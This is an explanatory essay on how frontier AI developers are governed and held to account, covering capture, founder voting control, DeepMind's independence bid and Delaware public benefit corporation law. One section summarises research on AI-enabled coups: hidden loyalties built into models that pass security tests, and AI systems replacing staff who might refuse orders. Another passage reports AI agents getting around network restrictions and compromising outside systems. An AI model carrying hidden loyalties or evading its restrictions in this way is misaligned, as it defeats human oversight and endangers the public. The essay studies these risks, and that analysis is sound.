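# To whom a frontier AI developer answers: investors, citizens, the state or humanity

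## What it means for a developer to be accountable, and to be captured

A frontier AI developer is a company or public body that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Many of the leading ones are companies in the United States: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. A small number of people at these companies decide what to train, how long to test it and whom to sell it to, and their decisions affect many people who neither work there nor own shares. Lawyers, founders and governments have devised different ways to control those few people. Some developers answer to a founder who holds most of the votes, others to a nonprofit or a trust. State law officers and defence ministries have leverage over some developers, governments own stakes in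 others, and some proposals would have several countries build the most capable systems together.

The companies describe their purpose in nearly the same words. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes three of their statements. Google DeepMind's mission is to build AI "responsibly to benefit humanity". Anthropic's certificate of incorporation names "the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI goes furthest, using a legal term to say that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Read literally, these statements make the companies answerable to some eight billion people. Whether the companies do answer to them depends on what answering involves.

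### Accountability needs a forum

In everyday political talk, "accountable" is mostly a compliment. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrower definition, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional tribunal or a superior. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined career. The forum need not impose them itself, so an ombudsman who can only report still counts if parliament acts on the reports.

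The definition excludes much of what is called accountability. A company that publishes a safety report is being transparent, but it is held to account only if a particular body scrutinises the report. Consulting the public before a decision is participation, and involves no judgement of what the company has done. Bovens acknowledges that some scholars would require only reporting and debate, but he includes sanctions because, he argues, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely providing information.

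Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, make the same distinction for AI. They want developers to record who took each consequential decision and who objected beforehand, but concede that such a record gives only "answerability" unless it can lead to correction or punishment. They say that at most laboratories an outsider can "ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". Customers can leave, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) finds that they fit the definition of a forum, but an "extremely forgiving" one. They are also the wrong forum for people harmed by a product they never bought.

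Accountability is also limited because it works after the fact. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, illustrate this from the US Constitution, where impeachment is an accountability mechanism because it punishes an act, while the presidential veto is a check because it prevents one. Fear of punishment also deters, so the two overlap in practice. But Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that when a decision cannot be undone, control exists only if someone can block it in time. If the release of a dangerous model cannot be undone, a developer needs checks as well as accountability, such as a power to halt the release.

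### Why humanity makes a poor forum

Humanity cannot summon a chief executive, ask questions or dismiss a director. Bovens had doubts even about agencies that account to "the public at large", because they often face no judgement or sanctions and no clearly defined group receives their account.

Grant and Keohane explain why the difficulty is worse across borders. People can claim a right to hold the powerful to account on two grounds: they delegated the power, or its use affects them. Delegation cannot support a global claim against multinational firms, because no group even remotely representative of the world authorised their creation. Being affected is too broad a ground, since it would entitle everyone who buys petrol to a say in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Within a democracy, the citizenry settles who has a claim, but there is no global citizenry, either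 in law or in people's sense of themselves. In a survey of 70 countries in the 1990s, only 15 percent of respondents identified primarily with their continent or the world.

Companies can still be judged. In the late 1990s, activists campaigned against Nike over sweatshop labour at its contractors. Grant and Keohane note that Nike had not necessarily broken any law, but the activists could use its reputation to hold it to widely shared norms. It's unclear how far this example applies to AI developers. Consumers can easily stop buying a company's shoes, but a developer that sells mainly to businesses and governments plausibly has less to fear from public disgust.

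So someone has to act for humanity. *Accountability in an unequal world* uses the term "surrogate accountability" for cases where someone sanctions the powerful on behalf of people too weak to do so themselves, and judges it usually inferior to ordinary accountability. One danger is that the surrogate misjudges the beneficiaries' interests. *Accountability-by-proxy in transnational non-state governance* examines labour-rights schemes in which consumers and activists hold decision makers to account on behalf of workers in poorer countries. In some cases the workers appear not to have welcomed the resulting policies.

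Several bodies could act as surrogates in holding frontier AI developers to account. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written to oppose a plan to restructure OpenAI, treats the public as the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit and appeals to state attorneys general to protect them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Any surrogate must also be held to account, which requires somebody able to judge and replace it.

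### Agents, trustees and directors

Economists describe such relationships in terms of a principal and an agent who acts on the principal's behalf. A landlord who hires a managing agent, for example, is a principal. As is typical, the agent knows more than the principal, in this case about the building, and may put in little effort or take a kickback from the plumber. The standard remedies are monitoring, incentives and the power to dismiss the agent. In this model, the principal's wishes are taken as given, and the agent fails by departing from them.

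Grant and Keohane contrast the agent with the trustee, who holds an office with duties and uses discretion to perform them, sometimes against the wishes of whoever made the appointment. Judges are the clearest example, since a judge who does the bidding of the president who appointed her is failing at her job. A developer with a public mission asks its directors to be something like trustees, while its investors may reasonably see them as agents.

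In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors. The board hires and fires the chief executive, approves the largest transactions and oversees the business. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. In a US business corporation, they owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, and shareholders can sue over a breach. Courts seldom second-guess an honest and informed decision, so these duties are more effective against self-dealing than against bad judgement.

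Directors' duty to shareholders can still constrain them. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports an example from the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis. When Elon Musk bid for Twitter in 2022, his offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that, on Gadinis's account, refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police the public square. A public benefit corporation, the legal form that Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted, is meant to give directors more discretion by having them weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests.

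Fiduciary duties have force because a beneficiary, or a public officer acting for one, can go to court. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, declares a fiduciary duty to humanity, but publishing it gave no member of the public a right to sue. The declaration may be sincere as a description of how OpenAI's directors ought to think, but it does not create a forum to which they must answer.

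### Capture, and how to prove it

An institution is captured when it comes to serve the interest of a narrower group instead of its stated purpose. The theory developed from the study of government regulators. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires the regulation that governs it, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never contained the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers have associated it with the idea ever since. Stigler inferred a policy's real purpose from who gains from it.

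Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think it is far too easy to infer capture from who benefits, because any policy leaves somebody better off. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because with age the commission would come round to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it establishes only that one interested observer predicted capture.

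Under their own test, anyone alleging capture should first offer an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the special interest. They should also show that the special interest intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. The test is demanding, and they accept that it will miss some real cases. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced, from weak capture, where special interests reduce the regulation's benefits but leave the public better off than with no regulation. They expect weak capture to be common.

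For an AI developer, the mission takes the place of the public interest in the definition of capture. A company whose only purpose is profit therefore cannot be captured by its shareholders, because it exists to serve them. A mission to benefit humanity is so broad that almost any conduct might fit it, and if no conduct would count as failing the mission, nobody can prove that the company has departed from it. The experts Ortutay interviewed said Anthropic's mechanisms leave the company wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

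Investors are one of the three groups most likely to capture a developer, because developers need a lot of their money. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Commitments that large push a company to seek revenue even if nobody orders it to. Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture also requires intent and action, so this pressure alone does not meet it.

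Insiders, meaning founders, executives and employees, get leverage from their knowledge and the threat of leaving. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that he was back four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The intent and the action are clear, but it is less clear whether reversing the decision moved OpenAI away from its mission. People also still dispute the reasons for the dismissal, so the episode is better evidence of who had power than of capture.

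The government of the day has power over a developer through contracts, licences, prosecutions and sometimes shares. A state that regulates a developer under general laws may be the best representative the public has. Capture begins when the people in office use their power over the developer for their own ends, such as staying in office or spying on their opponents.

### When AI systems replace the staff

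So far, all these captors have needed other people. An executive or a president who wants something outrageous done must find employees, officials or soldiers to do it, and some of them will refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently capable AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do these people's work and obey whoever is in charge, a very small group could seize power without winning anyone over, even in an established democracy.

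They describe three routes. A head of state or military commander could replace personnel with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. The leaders of an AI project could build a secret loyalty to themselves into systems that would pass security tests, enter service in an army or ministry, and later act on those leaders' behalf. Or a few senior people could keep for themselves the most capable systems for strategy, persuasion, cyberattack and weapons design, and build up power until nobody could resist them.

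The argument depends on AI systems being capable enough to replace people and reliably obedient, and neither is guaranteed. Developers could also train systems to refuse plainly unlawful orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves recommend rules against such misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for several independent parties. But the people in charge of a project have a large say in what its systems are trained to refuse. Similarly, Rosenbacke and colleagues think Anthropic and Microsoft are right to require that models never resist shutdown, but the rule leaves open who controls the shutdown. Human staff have not always used their leverage to support oversight either, and at OpenAI in 2023 they used it against the board.

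For this reason, the goals developers give their systems matter, as well as who runs the company. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people want, and Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with whom?* (2022), ask which people. Direct alignment means that a system does what its operator wants. Social alignment also considers the effects on larger groups or society, including costs that fall on others. Broad alignment goals are social goals that require systems to be safe and serve many people's interests, rather than only those of whoever controls them. A perfectly obedient system controlled by a captured developer would be directly aligned but would fail to meet these broad goals.

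### Five questions to put to any arrangement

Grant and Keohane list seven accountability mechanisms in world politics, from dismissal by a superior to loss of reputation. Five questions cover most of what matters when comparing developers.

1. Who appoints and removes the leaders? The answer can be split. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the trust has authority to appoint most of the directors.
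2. Who can sue or compel? This takes in courts and regulators, and anyone who can halt a release.
3. Who controls the money? A funder who can walk away may have more influence than a director with a vote.
4. Who gets the information? Even insiders can lack it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised outside systems. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.
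5. Who can change the rules? Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company.

The World Bank, which lends to governments for development, shows how the answers fit together. Its member states appoint the executive directors, who choose the president, and votes are weighted by financial contribution, so the rich countries dominate. The United States also has informal power over senior officials. Grant and Keohane write that those who severely antagonise the US government have to resign, and give the former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz as their example. Lawsuits are possible but difficult. Indian villagers sued the Bank's private-lending arm over a power plant it had financed, and in 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that the arm does not have absolute immunity, but the villagers later lost in the lower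 courts. The Bank's money comes from member governments and bond investors. The executive directors see the most information. People harmed by a project can ask an Inspection Panel to investigate, but the panel reports to the directors, who decide what to do. Changing the founding articles takes three-fifths of the members with 85 percent of the votes, so the United States, which holds more than 15 percent, can block any change.

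By these answers the Bank is quite accountable to the governments that fund it, above all to the US Treasury. It is much less accountable to the poor people it exists to help, who appoint nobody and can do little more than complain. Its purpose has also changed without a matching change to its founding articles. Grant and Keohane point out that the articles put postwar reconstruction first and mention less developed countries only in a subordinate clause, yet by the early 2000s the Bank was calling poverty reduction its overarching goal. That change was probably for the better, but poor people had no vote on it.

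## Companies controlled by shareholders or founders: Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

No nonprofit or trust controls Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Each is, or belongs to, a publicly traded company whose board only shareholders can elect. But founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, so outside shareholders have much less say than people usually assume.

### How investors put pressure on managers

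Shareholders of a listed company elect directors, usually every year, vote on mergers and can put proposals to the annual meeting. They can also sue, either in a derivative suit, where a shareholder brings the company's own claim against directors who harmed it, or in a class action, where many shareholders combine claims too small to pursue alone. Judges examine a deal most closely when a director or controlling shareholder has a personal interest in it, and may then make the defendants prove that it was fair.

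The share price puts pressure on managers even without a shareholder meeting or a lawsuit. When it falls, raising money and paying staff in shares become more expensive for the company, and executives who own shares get poorer. If it falls far enough, a bidder may buy control cheaply and replace the board. Managers who fear a takeover have reason to keep the price up even if no bidder appears.

Dual-class shares take voting power away from ordinary shareholders, which also removes the threat of a takeover. Meta's publicly traded Class A shares carry one vote each, and the Class B shares that insiders hold carry ten. Under this structure, a founder who owns one eleventh of a company, all in ten-vote shares, can match the votes of all other shareholders combined. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta and controls 60 percent of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete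 Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026).

Alphabet's shares carry one vote, ten votes or none. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have together held slightly more than half the votes in recent years. Neither has run the company since 2019, although Brin reportedly came out of retirement to help with AI (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Elon Musk holds a larger share of the votes at SpaceX, roughly 82.4 percent after its stock market listing, according to Fortune (2026).

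This kind of control used to be unusual. In 2025, 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Of the 31 technology companies that went public that year, 15 did. These figures come from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, and are cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's founders hold their narrow voting majority on most matters through a single special share.

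Investors who bought such shares have not obviously suffered. Ritter compared technology companies that have listed since 1980 with similar stocks. Three years after listing, the dual-class companies had outperformed those stocks by about 19 percentage points, while the single-class companies had trailed them by 2.4. Founder control may not have caused the difference. Founders can more easily insist on keeping the votes when investors are eager to buy in, so the better companies may have ended up with dual-class shares. Three years is also a short time in which to test the usual worry, that a founder will stay too long. And the figures measure shareholders' returns, not how the companies treated anyone else.

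A founder with a majority of the votes still has to care about the share price. Meta's shares lost about two-thirds of their value in 2022 while Zuckerberg was spending heavily on virtual reality, and that November he cut some 11,000 jobs. Other shareholders could not have voted him out, but he depended on employees who were paid partly in shares.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It needed money and computing power. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), drawing on a biography by Sebastian Mallaby, argues that co-founder Demis Hassabis understood the advantage of a rich parent company when he sold. But the founders did not want Google to control whatever they eventually built.

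The first limit on Google's control of DeepMind was a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported, citing a person familiar with the sale, that both companies had signed it in the year before Google bought DeepMind. According to 9to5Google's summary, Google could not unilaterally take control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and an ethics board would have sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks) that DeepMind created. Neither company made clear who sat on the board.

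The agreement was a remarkable concession on paper, since Google was paying for research whose most valuable result it might never control. But it is hard to see who could have enforced it. Google owned DeepMind, so if Google had broken the agreement, DeepMind's managers would have had to sue their own employer. The public had never seen the terms, so it could hardly have objected to a breach.

The founders then spent years negotiating for something stronger, but reportedly failed to get it. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* summarizes the journalist Parmy Olson's May 2021 report in the Wall Street Journal. The founders suggested, among other things, giving DeepMind the legal structure that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. A nonprofit has no owners who can collect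 its profits or sell it. Google replied that this made no sense given how much it had already invested. It was covering DeepMind's losses, which had reached £477 million in 2019 alone.

DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over. Oversight of its work would go to Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, so a group made up mostly of senior Google executives would judge Google's use of the technology. In public, DeepMind gave a milder account, saying it had "explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and still had operational autonomy. Olson relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans, so the details are less certain than the result, which is that DeepMind did not become a nonprofit.

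DeepMind's founders had the most leverage before the sale to Google, when they could still have refused it. By 2021 they were asking Google, which funded all their work, to give up what it was paying for. Google could prevail without breaking a promise, because it only had to decline to change DeepMind's structure.

DeepMind has since become even less separate from Google. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, under Hassabis. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman, and no one took over as chief executive. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs DeepMind day to day as a senior vice president and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. One engineer described the change to Nolan as a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google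 denies that power is moving from London to its Californian headquarters and says the unit will keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

Google can also rewrite the principles that DeepMind works under. After staff protested against a military contract called Project Maven in 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the promise in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter against that deal, and a group of DeepMind staff in London began a drive for a union, which Google has declined to recognise voluntarily. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at the company, resigned over the deal after months of internal advocacy that, by Turner's account, failed.

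Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, in the same week that Hassabis changed roles. Dean told the New York Times that outside a listed company "we might make decisions" that did not serve purely financial interests. Google will invest in Discovery Loop and supply its cloud computing, so Dean no longer reports to Google's management but will still depend on Google for some resources.

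### xAI, from public benefit corporation to part of SpaceX

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that includes a public purpose, but the company had dropped that status by May 2024. Earlier that year, Musk had sued OpenAI, which he helped found, for abandoning its original mission. xAI did not publicly announce its change of status, which became widely known only in August 2025, and the people the public benefit was supposed to reach had no vote on it.

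xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for investors, describes both as transactions "between entities under common control", meaning that Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller each time. Courts usually examine such deals closely because they can shift value from one group of outside shareholders to another. Musk's overlapping companies had already led to a lawsuit in 2024, when several Tesla shareholders accused him of diverting talent and resources from the carmaker to xAI. The case was still pending when SpaceX filed to go public.

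SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. It expected to raise about $74 billion, or nearly $86 billion if the banks managing the sale used their option to buy extra shares. Fortune estimated that SpaceX had already pledged more than three-quarters of the proceeds, partly to repay debt held by xAI's investors and others, leaving less than $18 billion to expand its AI business.

SpaceX's new shareholders get one vote per share, while Musk's Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Fortune (2026) reports that a group of fund overseers protested before the listing that, "as a mathematical matter", he could lose his job only by voting against himself. By their count, he owned 42 percent of the equity. SpaceX is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need a majority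 of independent directors.

Musk has more voting power at SpaceX, where shareholders cannot overturn him, than he once sought at Tesla. In early 2024 he wrote that he wanted about 25 percent of the votes there, "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned".

They will find it hard even to put a question to a vote. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a later version of the prospectus, a shareholder making a proposal must have held at least 3 percent of the voting shares for six months, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price. The shareholder must also solicit support from holders of 67 percent of the votes. Musk has about 82 percent, so nobody can do this without asking him for support. These rules do not apply to nominations of directors, but Musk has enough votes to decide those too.

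SpaceX also restricts shareholder lawsuits. It is a Texas company, and its bylaws send almost every dispute with shareholders to the Texas Business Court or, if a court rules that out, to arbitration. Shareholders give up jury trials, cannot bring class actions, and need a 3 percent stake to bring a derivative suit. A shareholder who sues a director must prove that the director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. Gross carelessness is not enough. If directors approved the release of a dangerous AI model without reading the warnings, a shareholder might be unable to recover anything from them, however much the company lost.

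Courts may not accept all of this. Federal law gives federal courts exclusive jurisdiction over some securities claims, and SpaceX acknowledges that its attempt to send those claims to a state court is untested. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expect challenges. They also say that banning class actions could force the company to fight an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

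A merger with Tesla, which Musk called a "good idea" in October 2026, could be an early test. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reports that SpaceX then confirmed it had formed a special committee to evaluate a combination, and that Tesla formed one to explore a deeper relationship. Boards use such committees to keep an interested party out of the negotiation, but Musk can decide who sits on the SpaceX board from which its committee is drawn. Selling their shares is the only response dissatisfied outside shareholders can make without anyone's permission.

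### *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* and harms to everyone else

James McRitchie, a shareholder activist, went to court in Delaware with a theory under which many outside shareholders, if they had power over a company like Meta, should use it to protect people the company harms. *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024) notes that he had the support of The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that wants investors to consider the whole market rather than one company at a time.

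As of June 2023, institutions held 75 percent of Meta's publicly traded stock. They typically own shares in many companies, so their returns follow the economy as a whole. If Meta earned an extra $100 million by doing something that cost other listed companies $300 million, a fund that owned 1 percent of every listed company would gain $1 million and lose $3 million. Zuckerberg, with about $67.6 billion in Meta shares, would gain. On this basis, McRitchie argued that Meta's directors owed their duties to shareholders as diversified investors, and had breached those duties by pursuing Meta's own profits at the expense of the economy.

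The complaint described the harms in detail, mostly from internal documents that a whistleblower disclosed. Meta's researchers had found that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Other staff had warned that a change to Facebook's algorithm was making the site an angrier place, and Zuckerberg allegedly refused fixes that would have reduced engagement. The board pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety, but in 2021 Meta spent $44 billion buying back its own shares.

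Meta's lawyers asked for dismissal on the ground that directors are supposed to serve their own company, and the judge agreed. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, took the allegations as true, as a court must at that stage, and held that they described no breach of duty. Directors owe "firm-specific" duties to the corporation and to its stockholders as investors in that corporation. He found that Delaware's precedents all rest on this assumption, though no earlier court had needed to state it, and that American courts have worked the same way since the early nineteenth century.

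Laster also doubted that McRitchie's rule would work well. Directors with most of their wealth in one company would have a conflict of interest, and judges would have to decide whether those directors could prove that their decisions had not damaged the economy, which is a lot to ask of a court hearing a dispute about one firm. He pointed out that a company may instead write a duty to diversified investors into its charter. At Meta, however, that would need the agreement of Zuckerberg, who can outvote all the other shareholders.

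The ruling does not require directors to do harm whenever it is profitable. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that shareholders cannot compel a board to limit the harm its company does to others, but that the board may have room to do so by choice. It also cautions that Laster's broad wording casts some doubt on that freedom. Even so, a Meta board that delayed a model for safety testing could usually defend the delay as good for Meta, since an accident would bring lawsuits and regulation.

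A disaster caused by an AI system could do much more harm than its developer could be made to pay for. It could damage hundreds of other businesses, and a pension fund that owned shares in all of them would lose far more than it could ever earn from one developer. Pension savers therefore have a financial reason to want caution from AI companies, but after *McRitchie* they cannot enforce it through directors' duties in Delaware, where Alphabet is also incorporated. A win for McRitchie would still have left out people who own no shares, and any harm that doesn't affect share prices.

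Laster compares the problem to pollution. A factory's owners keep all the extra profit from a dirtier process, while everyone nearby shares the harm. Law usually deals with this from outside the company, by banning the activity, taxing it or subsidising something cleaner. People who suffer a specific injury can also sue under ordinary law. Law360's *Residents Ask To Drop SpaceX From Data Center Noise Suit* describes a case in which Mississippi residents accused three companies led by Musk of causing a public nuisance with noisy generators at AI data centres. The residents later agreed to drop SpaceX from the suit. Noise is easier to sue over than many other harms because the victims know that they are affected and where the noise comes from. Someone who loses a job, or falls for a fraud that an AI model helped to write, would have much more trouble showing which company was responsible.

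### The case for leaving investors or founders in charge

One argument for investor control is that profit is easy to measure. Auditors check the accounts and the share price moves every day, so a board has trouble hiding failure. There are no such accounts for "the benefit of humanity". Laster's doubts about asking judges to weigh effects on the whole economy support this argument. A director who answers to everybody's interests can always defend a bad decision by naming some interest it served. But profit is a clear measure because it leaves so much out, including nearly everything that people outside the company have to fear from AI.

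Supporters can also point to funding. Google's cash let DeepMind run large losses for years, while Axios describes OpenAI and Anthropic as still scrambling for that kind of backing. SpaceX's listing complicates the argument, because investors put in tens of billions of dollars and got almost no control. Evidently, a developer can raise capital without giving up votes if investors are eager enough to own shares in it. By contrast, when DeepMind asked for independence, its funder, Google, could refuse.

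The argument for founder control is that it lets founders focus on the long term. Musk said in a July 2026 interview with The Economist, as reported by Webull, that he needed control to focus on the long term (five to ten years) because public companies face constant pressure for good quarterly results. Ritter's figures are at least compatible with this. Such control might matter a good deal for AI safety. If Zuckerberg held back a model for a year because it frightened him, the other shareholders could not dismiss him, whereas a chief executive without a majority of the votes might lose the job when the share price fell.

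The argument for investors depends on shareholders being able to punish bad management. Founder control weakens that ability, so a company can't have the full benefit of both. A founder who can resist impatient shareholders can also ignore valid objections from shareholders or a safety team. Founder control protects a developer from capture by investors, but it gives power to one insider, and whether the public gains depends on that person's judgement. Nobody outside the company chose that person, and there may be no way to replace them. If Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are right that AI systems could one day do the work of staff who might otherwise refuse an order, a leader whom nobody can remove becomes more dangerous.

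Holding a majority of the votes does not protect a company from its rivals either. Google had founder control, plenty of cash and no pressure to deliver short-term results, yet it reorganised DeepMind within weeks of Gemini 3.5 Pro missing its release dates in the summer of 2026. Pichai told staff that "we have to accelerate all this work". One engineer told Nolan that they had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time "because it is a race".

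## The public benefit corporation: what the law requires and what listed examples did

Under the rule that Laster applied in *McRitchie*, directors of a Delaware company serve that company and its shareholders unless the charter gives them a broader duty. Since 2013 Delaware has had a ready-made legal form for companies that want a broader duty, the public benefit corporation (PBC). It gives directors more freedom to act for the public but gives the public no power over them.

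### What the statute requires

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter has eight short sections, 361 to 368. Under section 361, a PBC follows the rest of the state's corporation law wherever the subchapter has no rule. It is a for-profit company, and shareholders elect its board in the usual way.

Section 362 requires the charter to state that the company is a PBC and to name at least one specific public benefit. This means a good effect, or a reduction in a bad one, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. The effect can be artistic, medical, scientific, economic or of several other kinds. The section sets no minimum size for the benefit, and "specific" can evidently be read broadly, since Anthropic's charter names the long-term benefit of humanity.

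Section 365(a) sets out the central duty. Directors must balance three things: the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. Suppose a developer has finished a model, and three more months of safety testing would cost it $1 billion in sales. An ordinary board could choose the delay only if it believed this was good for the company in the long run, while a PBC's board could approve it for the public's sake. But the PBC's board could also release the model at once, because the statute does not rank the three interests or give any of them a minimum weight.

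Directors who strike the balance badly have strong protection. Section 365(b) treats them as having met their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, notes that this last condition replaces the good-faith test for ordinary directors, and calls it "generously worded". Directors who own shares still count as disinterested unless their holdings would also create a conflict of interest in an ordinary company. So a founder with $5 billion in stock can count as disinterested when weighing profits against public safety.

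The same section rules out any duty to the people the company promises to help. Dammann gives the example of a company whose charter names the economic development of a particular city as its public benefit. If the company then did nothing for the city, the city could not sue to enforce the promise. Anthropic's beneficiaries could not sue to enforce its promise either.

The public is not entitled to a report either. Under section 366, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for the public benefit, the board's standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The directors therefore both choose the standards and judge the company against them. A developer could choose the number of safety papers it publishes as its standard and report success in a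 year when its products did a lot of damage. A charter may require annual reports, publication or certification by an outside body, but the law does not.

The other sections matter less here. A nonprofit without stock cannot merge with a PBC (section 363), share certificates must identify the company as a PBC (section 364), and the law for other companies is unchanged (section 368).

### Who can sue over balancing

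Under Section 367, plaintiffs can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

For any listed company worth more than $100 million, the $2 million threshold is lower than the 2 percent one. At a share price of $83, it comes to 24,097 shares. Shareholders can pool their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each would have enough. In a company worth $1 trillion, $2 million of stock is 0.0002 percent of the total. If the same company were private, the 2 percent rule would apply, and shareholders would need $20 billion of stock. SpaceX's bylaws require 3 percent for a derivative suit even though the company is listed.

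A stock market listing therefore makes a suit much more practical for someone outside the company. An advocacy group could conceivably raise $2 million. It would have to plan ahead, because Delaware's other conditions for derivative suits still apply, and one requires the plaintiff to have owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision.

Winning a lawsuit would be much harder. Dammann points out that a shareholder often loses no money when a company neglects its public benefit, so there may be no damages to claim. Many charters also excuse directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. Unless the charter says otherwise, a PBC director without a conflict of interest keeps that protection even after failing to balance the competing interests at all.

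In July 2026, thirteen years after the form became available, a Delaware court ruled for the first time on what PBC directors owe in a sale of control. The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students at American universities. In January 2025 the company was running short of cash, and its loan terms required it to hold at least $17 million by the end of the month. Two investment funds that were already MPower lenders and shareholders offered new money in return for an option to convert about $109 million of debt into shares, eventually at $2.25 each. MPower's 2021 funding round had priced its shares at $15.50. Full conversion would raise the funds' stake from about a quarter of the company to about 85 percent.

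*Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (Glover and Korn, 2026) reports that holders of more than half of MPower's stock demanded a vote on the deal, and that the company's chief executive and lawyers had recommended one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a vote. Shareholders with roughly 30 percent of the company then sued the committee, and also sued the funds for helping it.

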